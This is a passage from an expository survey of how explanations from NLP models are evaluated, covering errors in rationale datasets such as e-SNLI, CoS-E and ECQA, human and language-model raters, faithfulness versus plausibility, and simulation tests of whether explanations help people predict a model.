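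Some of these failures are the annotators' fault. In one FEVER example about an album's release date, the annotator left out the album's title, and without it the model's confidence fell almost to zero. Other failures come from the model. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" down in the hypothesis. The annotator correctly marked exactly those two words, but the model couldn't detect the contradiction from them alone.

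The scores also have a weakness when a model favours one class. A classifier for personal attacks predicted "no attack" even for an empty input, so an empty highlight scored as perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling both scores by the drop in confidence that an empty input causes. They also retrained RoBERTa on the marked words alone, and on three datasets it was more accurate than with the full text. This gain is weak evidence that the annotators marked the right words, because they knew the label when they marked them. In e-SNLI, for example, a pair with nothing marked in the premise has to be neutral, and a retrained model could learn that without understanding either sentence.

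Highlights also leave out the reasoning that connects the marked words, as in the stick pair. *LiTEx* (2025) shows that annotators can mark the same words but give different explanations, so a model can get a perfect token F1 even if its reason for the answer differs from the annotator's.

### Errors in the written references

Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations from their own dataset by hand, with the same partial credit as for the models' explanations. The total error rate was 9.62%, with rates of 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions. The three labels are about equally common in the dataset, yet the total is lower than the average of their rates, which is about 12%. The total may therefore understate how often the explanations are wrong.

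Entailment was harder because the worker had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, whereas one good point was enough for the other labels. Workers also had an incentive to write little, and many filled in a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers searched the whole dataset for explanations within a few characters of a known template and had workers rewrite the matches, which made up 11% of the total.

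Wiegreffe and Marasović caution that explanations resembling a template are not always wrong. One published example is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." This mostly repeats the two sentences it explains, but it is hard to see what else a worker could have written.

CoS-E is much worse. Rajani and colleagues collected one explanation per question, using a web form that rejected any explanation shorter than four words or copied from the question. Narang and colleagues found a question about what a little girl thinks boys have, with the answer "cooties", whose explanation was "american horror comedy film directed", which met the minimum length. For a question about what one fills with ink to print, the explanation was "health complications", which the form should have rejected as too short. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted duplicates in version 1.11 and found three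 explanations that occur 529, 522 and 134 times, together making up more than a tenth of the dataset's 10,962 entries.

Narang and colleagues wrote their own explanations for CoS-E questions, which scored 0.51 BLEU out of 100 against the references. Their largest model scored 5.17, presumably because it had learned the dataset's patterns. Crowd raters judged that only 16 of 100 CoS-E explanations supported the answer, compared with 30 of 100 from the model. *COPA-SSE* (2022) reports that one of its researchers read 1,200 CoS-E explanations and found only a small fraction acceptable.

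Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, built ECQA to replace CoS-E's explanations for the same questions. They hired a firm whose annotators listed facts supporting the correct option and facts against each of the others, then combined them into a paragraph. For a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, with the answer "air", the CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation describes a frisbee as a plastic disc designed for skimming through the air in an outdoor game, and adds that it can be outside or in a park at any time, even when nobody is playing. ECQA explanations average about 50 words, compared with 7 in CoS-E.

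Three judges compared the two datasets on 100 questions and preferred ECQA in 92.33% of cases and CoS-E in 0.33%. But in a separate check of ECQA, judges gave full marks to the facts supporting the right answer in 83.33% of samples, and to the facts against the wrong answers in only 66.67%. The length of ECQA's explanations is also a problem for overlap scoring, because a model that gives one good reason in ten words will miss most of a fifty-word reference.

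Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) made a more informative comparison in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*. They wrote vacuous rationales, which only restate the question and answer as a sentence, and asked raters which explanation they would give to someone who lacked the background knowledge. For ECQA, raters chose the dataset's explanation in 73% of cases and the vacuous one in 9%. For CoS-E, they chose the dataset's explanation in 3% of cases, the vacuous one in 5%, and neither in 92%.

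### Whether human explanations help a model

Another way to judge a reference is to test whether it helps a model answer the question. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, argue that this matters more than similarity in wording, and propose a score called TREU. They train one model on the questions alone and another on the questions with their human explanations. If $A_{0,E}$ is the accuracy of a model trained without explanations and tested with them, and the other subscripts work the same way, then

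$$\text{TREU} = (A_{E,E} - A_{0,0}) + (A_{0,E} - A_{0,0})$$

The table shows their results for T5, a 2019 language model. In the ComVE dataset, the task is to identify which of two sentences goes against common sense.

| Dataset | No explanations ($A_{0,0}$) | At test only ($A_{0,E}$) | In training and at test ($A_{E,E}$) | TREU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.591 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
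| CoS-E 1.0 | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.878 | 0.133 |
| e-SNLI | 0.907 | 0.676 | 0.981 | −0.157 |
| ComVE | 0.880 | 0.527 | 0.949 | −0.284 |

A model trained with explanations always did better than one that was never given any, even on CoS-E. Yao and colleagues conclude that explanations people call low-quality can still help a model. They got the same ranking of datasets with BART, a second language model.

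But the ranking puts e-SNLI, where about nine in ten explanations passed the audit, below CoS-E, where most are worthless to a reader. One reason is that T5 already answered 90.7% of e-SNLI correctly without explanations, so they could add at most 9.3 points. Another is that a model trained without explanations has not seen inputs in that format, so the extra text can cause errors. On neutral pairs, accuracy fell by more than 40% when such a model received explanations. Yao and colleagues suspect that phrases such as "does not imply" misled it. TREU therefore depends on the explanations, the difficulty of the task and how well the model handles unfamiliar text. Unlike simulatability gain, it measures how much explanations help a model find the correct label.

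Leakage is a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues found that ECQA explanations usually contain the answer, which makes an accuracy of 98.9% on ECQA less impressive. People who saw only the explanation and the answer options picked the right answer for 78% of ECQA questions and 43% of CoS-E questions.

To separate leakage from real help, one of the researchers sorted the 1,221 explanations in CoS-E's development set by hand. Only 59 gave background knowledge without revealing the answer, such as "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" for a question about a basketball with a hole in it. Another 82 gave background knowledge and revealed the answer, 547 only revealed the answer, and 533 did neither (for example, "This word is most relevant"). The researchers then trained T5 with all the CoS-E training explanations and tested it on each group. T5 answered 71% of questions correctly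 with explanations that only gave background knowledge, 58% with those that did neither, and 96% with those that only revealed the answer.

So background knowledge seems to help, but much less than being told the answer. Sun and colleagues also report that training with 5% of the explanations raised accuracy on the 59 clean cases by 47%, from 40.68% to 59.89%. The difference is about 11 questions, and the model that scored 40.68% was given explanations at test time without having trained on them. Their results on QuaRTz are better evidence, because that dataset's background statements don't reveal the answer. T5 answered 70.88% of the QuaRTz questions correctly without the statements, and 81.51% after training and testing with them.

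ECQA explanations also leak the answer through their order, because they always discuss the correct option first. After training on 5% of them in the original order, T5 reached 93.94% accuracy on test explanations in that order but 76.66% when the researchers shuffled the sentences. It had partly learned to choose whichever option came first. A model that generates ECQA-style explanations could learn the same order and overlap more with the references without reasoning any better.

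### Different reasons for the same answer

Even without any of these errors, the reasons in a reference would still depend on who wrote it. Annotators differ, for example, in how much they write. Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, found that the longest explanation for each pair in the e-SNLI development set averages 18.3 tokens and the shortest averages 9.1.

Annotators also give different reasons for the same label, which LiTEx calls within-label variation, and even one person's reasons can vary. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five annotators labeled and explained the same hypotheses twice, once with a written premise and once with an image. The researchers compared each annotator's two explanations for 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. Of the 391 pairs in which both explanations clearly supported the same label, 157 (40%)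 gave different reasons. The rate for ordinary items may well be lower, because the researchers chose items on which the labels had shifted and the change of premise gave annotators different evidence to cite. Still, a single reference records only one of several reasons the same annotator might have given.

This raises an objection in principle to scoring explanations by their overlap with human ones, because a model can answer correctly for a good reason that no annotator marked. Carton and colleagues give a real example, an abusive Wikipedia comment in which the annotator marked one insult and missed another. Deleting the marked insult lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, because the other insult was enough. If the classifier had highlighted only the missed insult, it would have identified sound evidence but received a token F1 of zero.

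More references reduce this problem. A second annotator, for example, might have marked the missed insult. COPA-SSE has up to nine explanations for each of 1,500 commonsense questions, with crowd ratings of their quality, so a researcher can compare a model's explanation with the closest good one. Agreement ceilings also help, by showing how much mismatch is normal. If two careful people reach a token F1 of 0.65, a model that scores 0.60 has done well.

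However, a ceiling depends on who is compared with whom. On Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared annotators with the majority vote of their own small group and got 0.80. Narang and colleagues marked reviews themselves, compared their highlights with the dataset's, and got 0.29. Models can also exceed the ceiling without explaining better. On MultiRC, Narang and colleagues' own highlights scored a token F1 of 51.8 out of 100 and their largest model's scored 76.9, yet raters accepted 51% of the dataset's highlights and 50% of the model's. The researchers think the model had learned quirks of the references.

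Extra references also don't help when the model's actual reason is a bad one. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier that saw the hypothesis but not the premise, and it labeled 66 of 100 test pairs correctly. It could do this because some words go with certain labels in the data. For example, "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions. A faithful explanation of such a prediction would mention the word and the pattern, but it wouldn't match any reference, because no annotator would give that as a reason why two sentences contradict each other.

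## Asking people, or models in their place, whether an explanation supports the prediction

Researchers can ask people to read and judge an explanation instead of comparing it with a reference. A reader can accept a good reason that no annotator thought of. But the results depend a lot on whom the researchers ask and what they ask them.

### One question and five raters

Narang and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each explanation supported the predicted label. They kept the question simple because many of the workers were not language experts. They used 100 examples from each of four datasets and collected five ratings per example. Every batch of ten included an attention check, a question whose answer the researchers already knew. If a worker failed the check or skipped a question, the researchers discarded the batch and collected new ratings. An explanation counted as correct if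 at least three of the five raters accepted it.

The researchers put the datasets' own explanations through the same procedure. In the table, the human overlap scores measure how well a second set of human explanations matched the references, and the model is the largest one the researchers trained.

| Dataset | Overlap score | People's overlap | Model's overlap | Dataset's explanations accepted | Model's explanations accepted |
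|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | BLEU | 22.5 | 33.7 | 78% | 90% |
| CoS-E | BLEU | 0.5 | 5.2 | 16% | 30% |
| Movie Reviews | token F1 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 99% | 94% |
| MultiRC | token F1 | 51.8 | 76.9 | 51% | 50% |

On Movie Reviews, the model's highlights matched the references poorly, but raters accepted nearly all of them, probably because a long review contains more good evidence than the annotator marked.

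On e-SNLI, raters accepted the model's explanations more often than the crowd workers'. Narang and colleagues suggest that their model explains at a human or superhuman level. With 100 examples, each acceptance rate has a margin of error of six to eight points, so the model's lead is probably real but could be small. The crowd workers also had little incentive to write well. One of the model's explanations states that a person cannot be napping and getting ready to bowl at the same time, which is correct and follows the usual template for contradictions. A model that reliably fills in this template can satisfy raters more often than people who are sometimes careless.

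Acceptance rates also depend on how strict the raters are. Camburu and colleagues found errors in about one in ten of the e-SNLI explanations they graded themselves, but Narang and colleagues' raters rejected 22 of 100. A score of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without another score from the same raters to compare it with.

Raters saw one highlighted passage at a time, so they could reject a bad passage but could not notice a missing one. If a model relied on six passages in a film review but output only "the acting was terrible", raters would accept that passage and the model would get full marks. The test effectively measures precision without recall, as Narang and colleagues acknowledge. Raters may also have rejected some useful passages, because MultiRC questions draw on several sentences, and a sentence can be necessary for the answer without supporting it on its own. This might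 be why raters accepted only about half of that dataset's own highlights.

Majority votes also hide disagreement. The system in *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) writes a separate explanation for each of the three possible labels, and a second network reads the explanations and chooses a label. Five annotators judged its explanations for 100 sentence pairs. The most accurate version labeled 91 pairs correctly. An annotator accepted its explanations for 82.4 of them on average, but all five accepted only 69. On a dataset with more varied sentences, it labeled 64 of 100 pairs correctly. Each of three annotators accepted 45.7 explanations on average, and all three accepted 33.

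Kumar and Talukdar also rebuilt the explain-then-predict system of Camburu and colleagues, who had judged 64.27% of its explanations correct where the label was right. For the rebuilt system, the figure was 92.47% on average, or 76.62% if all five annotators had to agree. The rebuilt system used newer pretrained networks and probably explained better, but the new annotators may also have been more lenient. To separate the two effects, the same people would have to rate both systems.

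### Separate questions for separate faults

Because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show what is wrong with an explanation, *e-ViL* also had annotators mark the explanation's main shortcomings. An explanation might justify the answer too weakly, as "because it's cloudy" does for the answer that the sea is not calm. It might misdescribe the image, for example by mentioning a person on a surfboard when the picture shows a dog. Or it might make no sense, like "a man cannot be a man".

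These marks help explain why people rated one model, e-UG, above its three competitors. Annotators found that e-UG misdescribed the image in 15.9% of cases, compared with 20.4% to 25.0% for the others. But they marked 25.0% of its explanations as insufficient justification, which was within the others' range of 23.1% to 26.4%.

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, divided the judgment further. They studied GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Their raters first saw an explanation without the question it answered, and said whether it was grammatical and whether it was true. They could also reply that they needed more information to judge, which indicated that the explanation did not make sense alone. The raters then saw the question and the answer, and judged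 whether the explanation

- added facts or reasoning that the question and answer did not contain,
- offered information relevant to justifying the answer,
- gave too little information, enough or too much, and
- was acceptable overall.

The question about new information is meant to catch vacuous rationales. For example, when GPT-3 had to explain why a person's bladder is "empty" immediately after peeing, it wrote "After peeing, the bladder is empty," which is true and grammatical but explains nothing.

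The table shows average ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. For commonsense questions, raters judged whether an explanation supported the prediction only if they had found some new information in it.

| Explanations | New information | Supports the answer | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, commonsense questions | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| ECQA | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, sentence pairs | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
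| e-SNLI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Raters thought ECQA's explanations added more information than GPT-3's and supported the answer better, yet rated them less acceptable. One reason is that the form didn't show the wrong answer options, so ECQA's remarks about them must have seemed off topic, and raters often marked its explanations as too long. They also gave ECQA much lower marks for grammar. Across all the explanations, acceptability correlated most strongly with grammar (0.31), less with support for the answer (0.22) and hardly at all with new information (0.05). If a study collects only an overall rating, well-written explanations can therefore score well even when they contain very little information.

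In pilot tests for this study, the researchers found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. They therefore gave GPT-3 the correct answers to explain, whether or not it would have chosen them itself, and told raters to accept those answers. This makes the ratings fairer, but it means the study tests how well a model can justify a given answer.

The researchers also had three raters choose between GPT-3's explanation and the dataset's for each of 250 items. Some votes were ties. GPT-3's prompt contained between 8 and 24 example explanations, which the researchers took from the dataset in one version and wrote themselves in the other.

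| Dataset | Examples from the dataset: prefer GPT-3 | Prefer dataset | Examples by the researchers: prefer GPT-3 | Prefer dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% | 20.3% | 78.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | 34.4% | 52.7% | 45.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% | 63.6% | 40.7% | 49.6% |

With better examples in the prompt, the same model's explanations went from clearly losing to ECQA's to tying with them. A result like "people prefer human explanations" may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

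### How well raters agree

Many of these studies report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if the ratings were assigned at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha, which measures agreement between raters, is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. It was between 0.2 and 0.5 when raters directly compared GPT-3's explanations with those in the datasets. When they judged whether GPT-3's explanations were acceptable, alpha was 0.28 for commonsense questions and 0.52 for sentence pairs. For the datasets' explanations, it was only 0.04 for ECQA and 0.15 for e-SNLI.

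Alpha can be low even when raters mostly agree. Nearly all of them called GPT-3's commonsense explanations grammatical, but alpha for this question was −0.01. When almost every rating is the same, chance alone would produce very little disagreement, so a few differing ratings are enough to bring alpha down to zero. Raters really did disagree about the acceptability of ECQA's explanations. The average rating there was near the middle of the scale, so near-identical ratings can't explain the low alpha.

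The acceptance rate depends heavily on how many raters must agree. At least two of three raters accepted 77.9% of GPT-3's commonsense explanations, but all three accepted only 46.3%. For sentence pairs, the figures were 51.0% and 31.5%.

Training the raters can help. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, first hired crowd workers in the United States who had completed at least 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more. Their alpha was only 0.139. The researchers then replaced them with seven graduate students, who rated 300 human-written explanations for informativeness and clarity and reached an alpha of 0.721.

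The students had studied examples of low, moderate and high quality, and had to match the expected answers on at least nine of ten test questions. Their agreement therefore partly shows that they had learned the researchers' standard, which may not be a good one. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a rater needs to know the subject. In their example, a layperson is impressed by the technical terms in an explanation of a medical diagnosis, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Laypeople could therefore agree perfectly about such an explanation and all be wrong.

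### Why ratings cannot establish faithfulness

Even expert raters who agree with each other would be judging plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to keep human judgments of an explanation's quality out of any test of faithfulness. To check faithfulness, a rater would have to know the process that produced the prediction, but she sees only the input, the prediction and the explanation. She can only compare the explanation with her own idea of a good reason. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg object to using correct labels as a standard. Such labels reflect what people think the model should do, and an explanation method ought to work just as well on the model's mistakes.

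Kumar and Talukdar's experiments illustrate the point, although they ran them for a different purpose. The second network in their system was supposed to check whether each explanation was valid for the sentence pair. They suspected that it might instead use the phrasing to identify which label the explanation was for, such as entailment, and then judge whether that label fit the pair without using the explanation's content. To prevent this, they trained one version on extra examples in which it had to score the right explanation above explanations for the same label taken from other pairs.

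They then tested both versions with swapped explanations, each taken from another pair but written for the same label. The accuracy of the version without the extra training fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so it had hardly been using the content of the explanations. The other version's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, which is close to guessing. But human ratings of the two versions' original explanations were almost identical, so they did not show that the first version was largely ignoring what its explanations said. Annotators accepted an average of 80.8 out of 100 explanations from the first version and 82.4 from the second, and they unanimously accepted 69 from each.

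Wiegreffe and colleagues found similar evidence about GPT-3, which got only 50.8% of the commonsense questions right on its own. Its explanations of the correct answers averaged 0.5 for acceptability whether or not it had answered correctly. An acceptable explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model would give that answer, and even poorer evidence that the stated reason led to it. The researchers advised against using GPT-3's explanations in real applications until people understand this better.

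A low rating doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, because the model's real reason may be a bad one, such as the bank's use of postcodes.

A rater who saw more of the model's behavior could learn something about its process. For example, a loan officer who saw a hundred of the bank's decisions might notice that income makes no difference. But she would then be comparing the explanation with what the model does, which is a different test from asking her whether one explanation supports one decision.

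It is still useful to know whether an explanation supports the prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments that a person can evaluate before making her own decision. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis can check whether the patient has the symptoms it cites and whether they point to that disease. If the argument is sound, it doesn't matter much how the model reached the diagnosis. This approach works well when the reader wants to know whether the answer is right and can check the argument. It doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their proposal, because the doctor in this example could safely act on a sound argument even if the model had invented it afterwards.

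Evaluating explanations as arguments is also difficult because arguments can change the judgment of the people evaluating them. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible an answer was on a five-point scale from "impossible" to "very likely". They saw the answer alone, with an argument for it, with an argument against it, or with both. The arguments, written by language models, swayed the ratings of both people and language models. A rater who has just read a fluent case for a wrong answer may find that answer more believable. *e-ViL* partly guards against this by having annotators answer the question before they see any explanation.

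### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive. Huang and colleagues paid their students $450 for 30 hours of rating, while ChatGPT rated the same explanations in two hours for $2. If a model's ratings matched people's closely enough, researchers could rate every version of a system instead of only the final one.

One approach is to train a model on human ratings. Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 write five explanations for each item and collected three yes-or-no ratings of each explanation. They then trained a smaller language model as a filter, which reads the question, the answer and an explanation and predicts whether people would accept the explanation. For 59.9% of the commonsense test questions, all three raters had accepted the filter's top choice. The figure was 30.6% for explanations chosen at random and 52.0% for those to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability.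 The best possible result was 82.0%, because the remaining questions had no explanation that all three raters accepted.

With the filter, raters preferred GPT-3's explanations to ECQA's by 70.1% to 19.9%. However, they hardly agreed on which questions were exceptions (alpha = 0.05). The filter made little difference when GPT-3's explanations were compared with e-SNLI's.

A version of the filter that was given only the explanation, without the question or answer, still scored 47.3%, so a good part of what raters accept can be detected from the explanation alone. But the full filter selected for more than good writing. On the commonsense questions where it changed the choice of explanation, the average rating for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and the rating for support from 0.5 to 0.9, while the rating for grammar fell.

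Huang and colleagues used ChatGPT without any special training. The 300 explanations came from e-SNLI, from a collection of fact-checks, and from a collection of explanations of why a post is implicitly hateful. The researchers gave ChatGPT definitions of informativeness and clarity, with examples of high and low scores, and had it rate each explanation three times from 1 to 7. Its average ratings correlated with the students' at between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the dataset and on whether it was rating informativeness or clarity. It tended to give lower ratings than the students did.

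The match was much worse for exact scores. The F1 score, averaged over the rating levels, was between 0.85 and 1.00 when the researchers divided the scale into "low" and "high", but between 0.36 and 0.58 with all seven levels. The two-level results are less impressive than they look because most of the explanations were rated highly. For the hateful posts, a program that always answered "high" would have had an F1 of about 0.96 on both qualities, and ChatGPT scored 0.97 and 0.95. ChatGPT did better than the constant answer on e-SNLI, where it scored 0.88 for informativeness and the constant answer would have scored 0.60.

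ChatGPT was better at choosing between two explanations. Its choices matched the students' earlier scores about 3 points better than the students' own new choices did on clarity, and about 5 points worse on informativeness. It still did poorly when the explanations were close in quality.

People wrote all of these explanations, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT favours text like its own. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention that this self-preference could distort tests involving model-written text. It matters especially for self-explanations if the rater and the task model are the same or closely related. Model raters are also reputed to prefer longer answers, so they could rate an ECQA-style paragraph above a sound ten-word reason.

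### Checklists, and models that agree with each other

A rubric breaks quality into a list of specific requirements. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to check such a list while training another model to reason. Two of the researchers independently checked 664 items from 100 pieces of reasoning. The checking model and the researchers agreed on whether the reasoning met the requirement for 89.3% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76. They agreed less often (80.7%) about which step of the reasoning an item referred to.

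In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), the rubric lists the legal issues in a case. For each issue, the rater decides whether the model's reasoning mentions it and reaches the right conclusion. Two groups of Korean lawyers did this for 44 problems and agreed strongly with each other. Ten language models did the same task. The strong ones from Google and OpenAI agreed with the lawyers to a significant degree, while weaker open models agreed with them only to a limited extent.

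*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) reports worse results from general questions about the same kind of material. The models judged whether highlighted passages from European Court of Human Rights cases were sufficient for the outcome and supported it. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly fair at best (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and they often contradicted themselves about the same document. The study covered only 30 documents. It also used open models such as Llama and Mixtral, so the weaker results may be due to the models as much as to the questions.

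A model rater can be useful even if it is stricter than people. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged whether rationales about persuasive images were properly grounded. It accepted 247 rationales, and a majority of human raters accepted 238 of them. But it rejected 33 others that people accepted, about one in eight of the rationales people thought were good. This makes it a reasonable first screen for a researcher who mainly wants to avoid bad rationales and can accept losing some good ones. It cost about 1.7 cents per rationale, compared with the researchers' estimate of 60 cents for three human raters.

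Some researchers check a model rater by comparing it with other models. This is weak evidence, because models that learned from similar text can share mistaken preferences. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which warns that "reliability is not validity", had three people and three language models assess legal reasoning. The people disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases about whether a step was present. The models were also consistent with each other, but not with the people.

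*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models rated self-explanations. Two of the three models agreed closely on how trustworthy the explanations were (a correlation of 0.86), while the third model's ratings had almost no correlation with either of theirs. None of the three models' ratings correlated significantly with the ratings in a user study. The highest correlation, 0.51, is not negligible, but the published significance levels imply that it was calculated from only about a dozen data points, too few to show whether the models' ratings were any good.

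Some researchers also ask model raters directly about faithfulness. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five standard methods for explaining classifiers and other predictive models. These explanations are mostly lists or charts of important input features, such as the facts about a phone customer that suggest he will cancel his contract. GPT-5.4 scored them from 1 to 7 on eight qualities while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user. When 48 people rated six of the explanations for one customer, their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with GPT-5.4's.

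One of the eight questions was how closely the explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. For two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings on this question with a deletion test. They removed the features in order of their claimed importance and measured how much the model's output changed. If GPT-5.4 could recognize faithful explanations, its ratings should have been higher where the output changed more, but the correlation between the two was −0.13.

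The method used to produce an explanation accounted for about 87% of the variation in GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings, and SHAP got the highest scores. The prompt named the method, so GPT-5.4 may have been repeating what it had learned about each method's reputation. The ratings also correlated (up to 0.75) with how stable an explanation was when the input changed slightly, but Fleischhauer and colleagues caution that this may only be because SHAP was both more stable than LIME and rated higher. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about human raters applies here too, because GPT-5.4 saw the explanations and a description of the model but none of the model's computations.

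## Testing whether people predict the model better

In a simulation test, researchers compare people's predictions with the task model's real outputs, so they can mark each prediction right or wrong, which they can't do when they ask people to rate an explanation, because a rating is only an opinion.

Doshi-Velez and Kim made this test part of a wider scheme that sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. At the most realistic level, experts use the explanations in their own jobs, and researchers measure whether they perform better, for example whether doctors improve at diagnosing patients. The middle level simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. It includes forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output for a given input, and counterfactual simulation, in which they say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. The third and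 cheapest level involves no people and uses a formal proxy, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

### Predicting a model that answers questions about images

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about images. Some workers guessed whether the model would answer correctly, and others guessed its exact answer. Each of the 280 workers saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 images. The first 50 images were for practice, and some workers were told after each practice guess what the model had done.

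Without this feedback, workers correctly predicted whether the model would succeed or fail in 62.7% of cases, only slightly better than always guessing that it would succeed (58.3%). With feedback, they were right in about 75.8%. Feedback also raised their accuracy at predicting the model's exact answers from 21.3% to 51.1%. Workers learned, for instance, that the model is bad at counting people and that it gives the time as "daytime" instead of a clock time.

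None of the explanations, which were visual rather than written, made a statistically significant difference to how well people predicted the model, with or without feedback. One was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, and the others were maps of the parts of the image that mattered most to the model.

The bar chart may have contained too little information. When the researchers trained a small network to detect failures from the five highest confidence values, it was right only 61.4% of the time. A network that received the question and one kind of map was right 73.1% of the time, so the maps probably contained clues that people missed. But that network had trained on far more than 50 examples. The researchers also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

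### How Hase and Bansal isolated the effect of explanations

In that study and two others, participants saw explanations of the same items they had to predict. This is risky because some explanations reveal the output. LIME, for example, comes with a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore separated the explained items from the test items. Their forward test has four phases:

1. The participant studies 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
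2. She predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. She returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. She predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without explanations of those inputs.

The counterfactual test has two rounds. In both, participants see an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, then predict the model's output for the altered version. In the second round they also see an explanation of the original prediction. The researchers chose the altered versions so that the model's output stayed the same half the time, so copying the original prediction doesn't help.

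They also chose test inputs so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. Without this control, participants can predict the model well by answering the questions themselves. Suppose a model is right on 90% of two-option questions, and a participant who ignores the model is right on 70%. If their errors are unrelated, her answers match the model's 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). If an explanation teaches her enough about the subject to be right 90% of the time, her answers match 82% of the time. Her score rises by 16 points even though she has learned nothing about when this model makes mistakes. On balanced inputs, she would match the model half the time both before and after the explanation.

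However, balancing makes the test less like normal use. One model was wrong on about 19% of ordinary inputs but on half of the test items.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One task was to predict whether a classifier would label a film review positive or negative. The other used tabular data, census records from which a classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

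- LIME listed five features with a weight for each.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes a positive prediction very likely.
- Prototype showed a similar known example. This method has its own classifier, which labels inputs by their similarity to such examples.
- Decision Boundary showed edits to the input that would change the prediction.
- Composite combined the other four.

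The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two result columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

| | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
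| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME on census records and Prototype in the counterfactual test show improvements larger than their margins of error. Even if no method worked, about one comparison in twenty would look significant by chance, so this is fairly weak evidence for either method. The other results are also weak evidence against the remaining methods, because most of the margins are wide enough to include a real improvement of ten points.

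Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but some of it could come from practice, because participants saw every item twice and no group repeated the test without explanations. Practice probably had little effect in the forward test, where scores fell slightly for three of the five methods. The forward test was also hard because participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples.

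One review and its altered version show how explanations helped people predict the classifier's output. The classifier rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version changed "sucks" to "bothers" but kept "funny moment", the words that LIME had marked as positive, and the output stayed positive. People predicted this correctly in three of six responses before seeing explanations from LIME or Prototype, and in five of six afterward.

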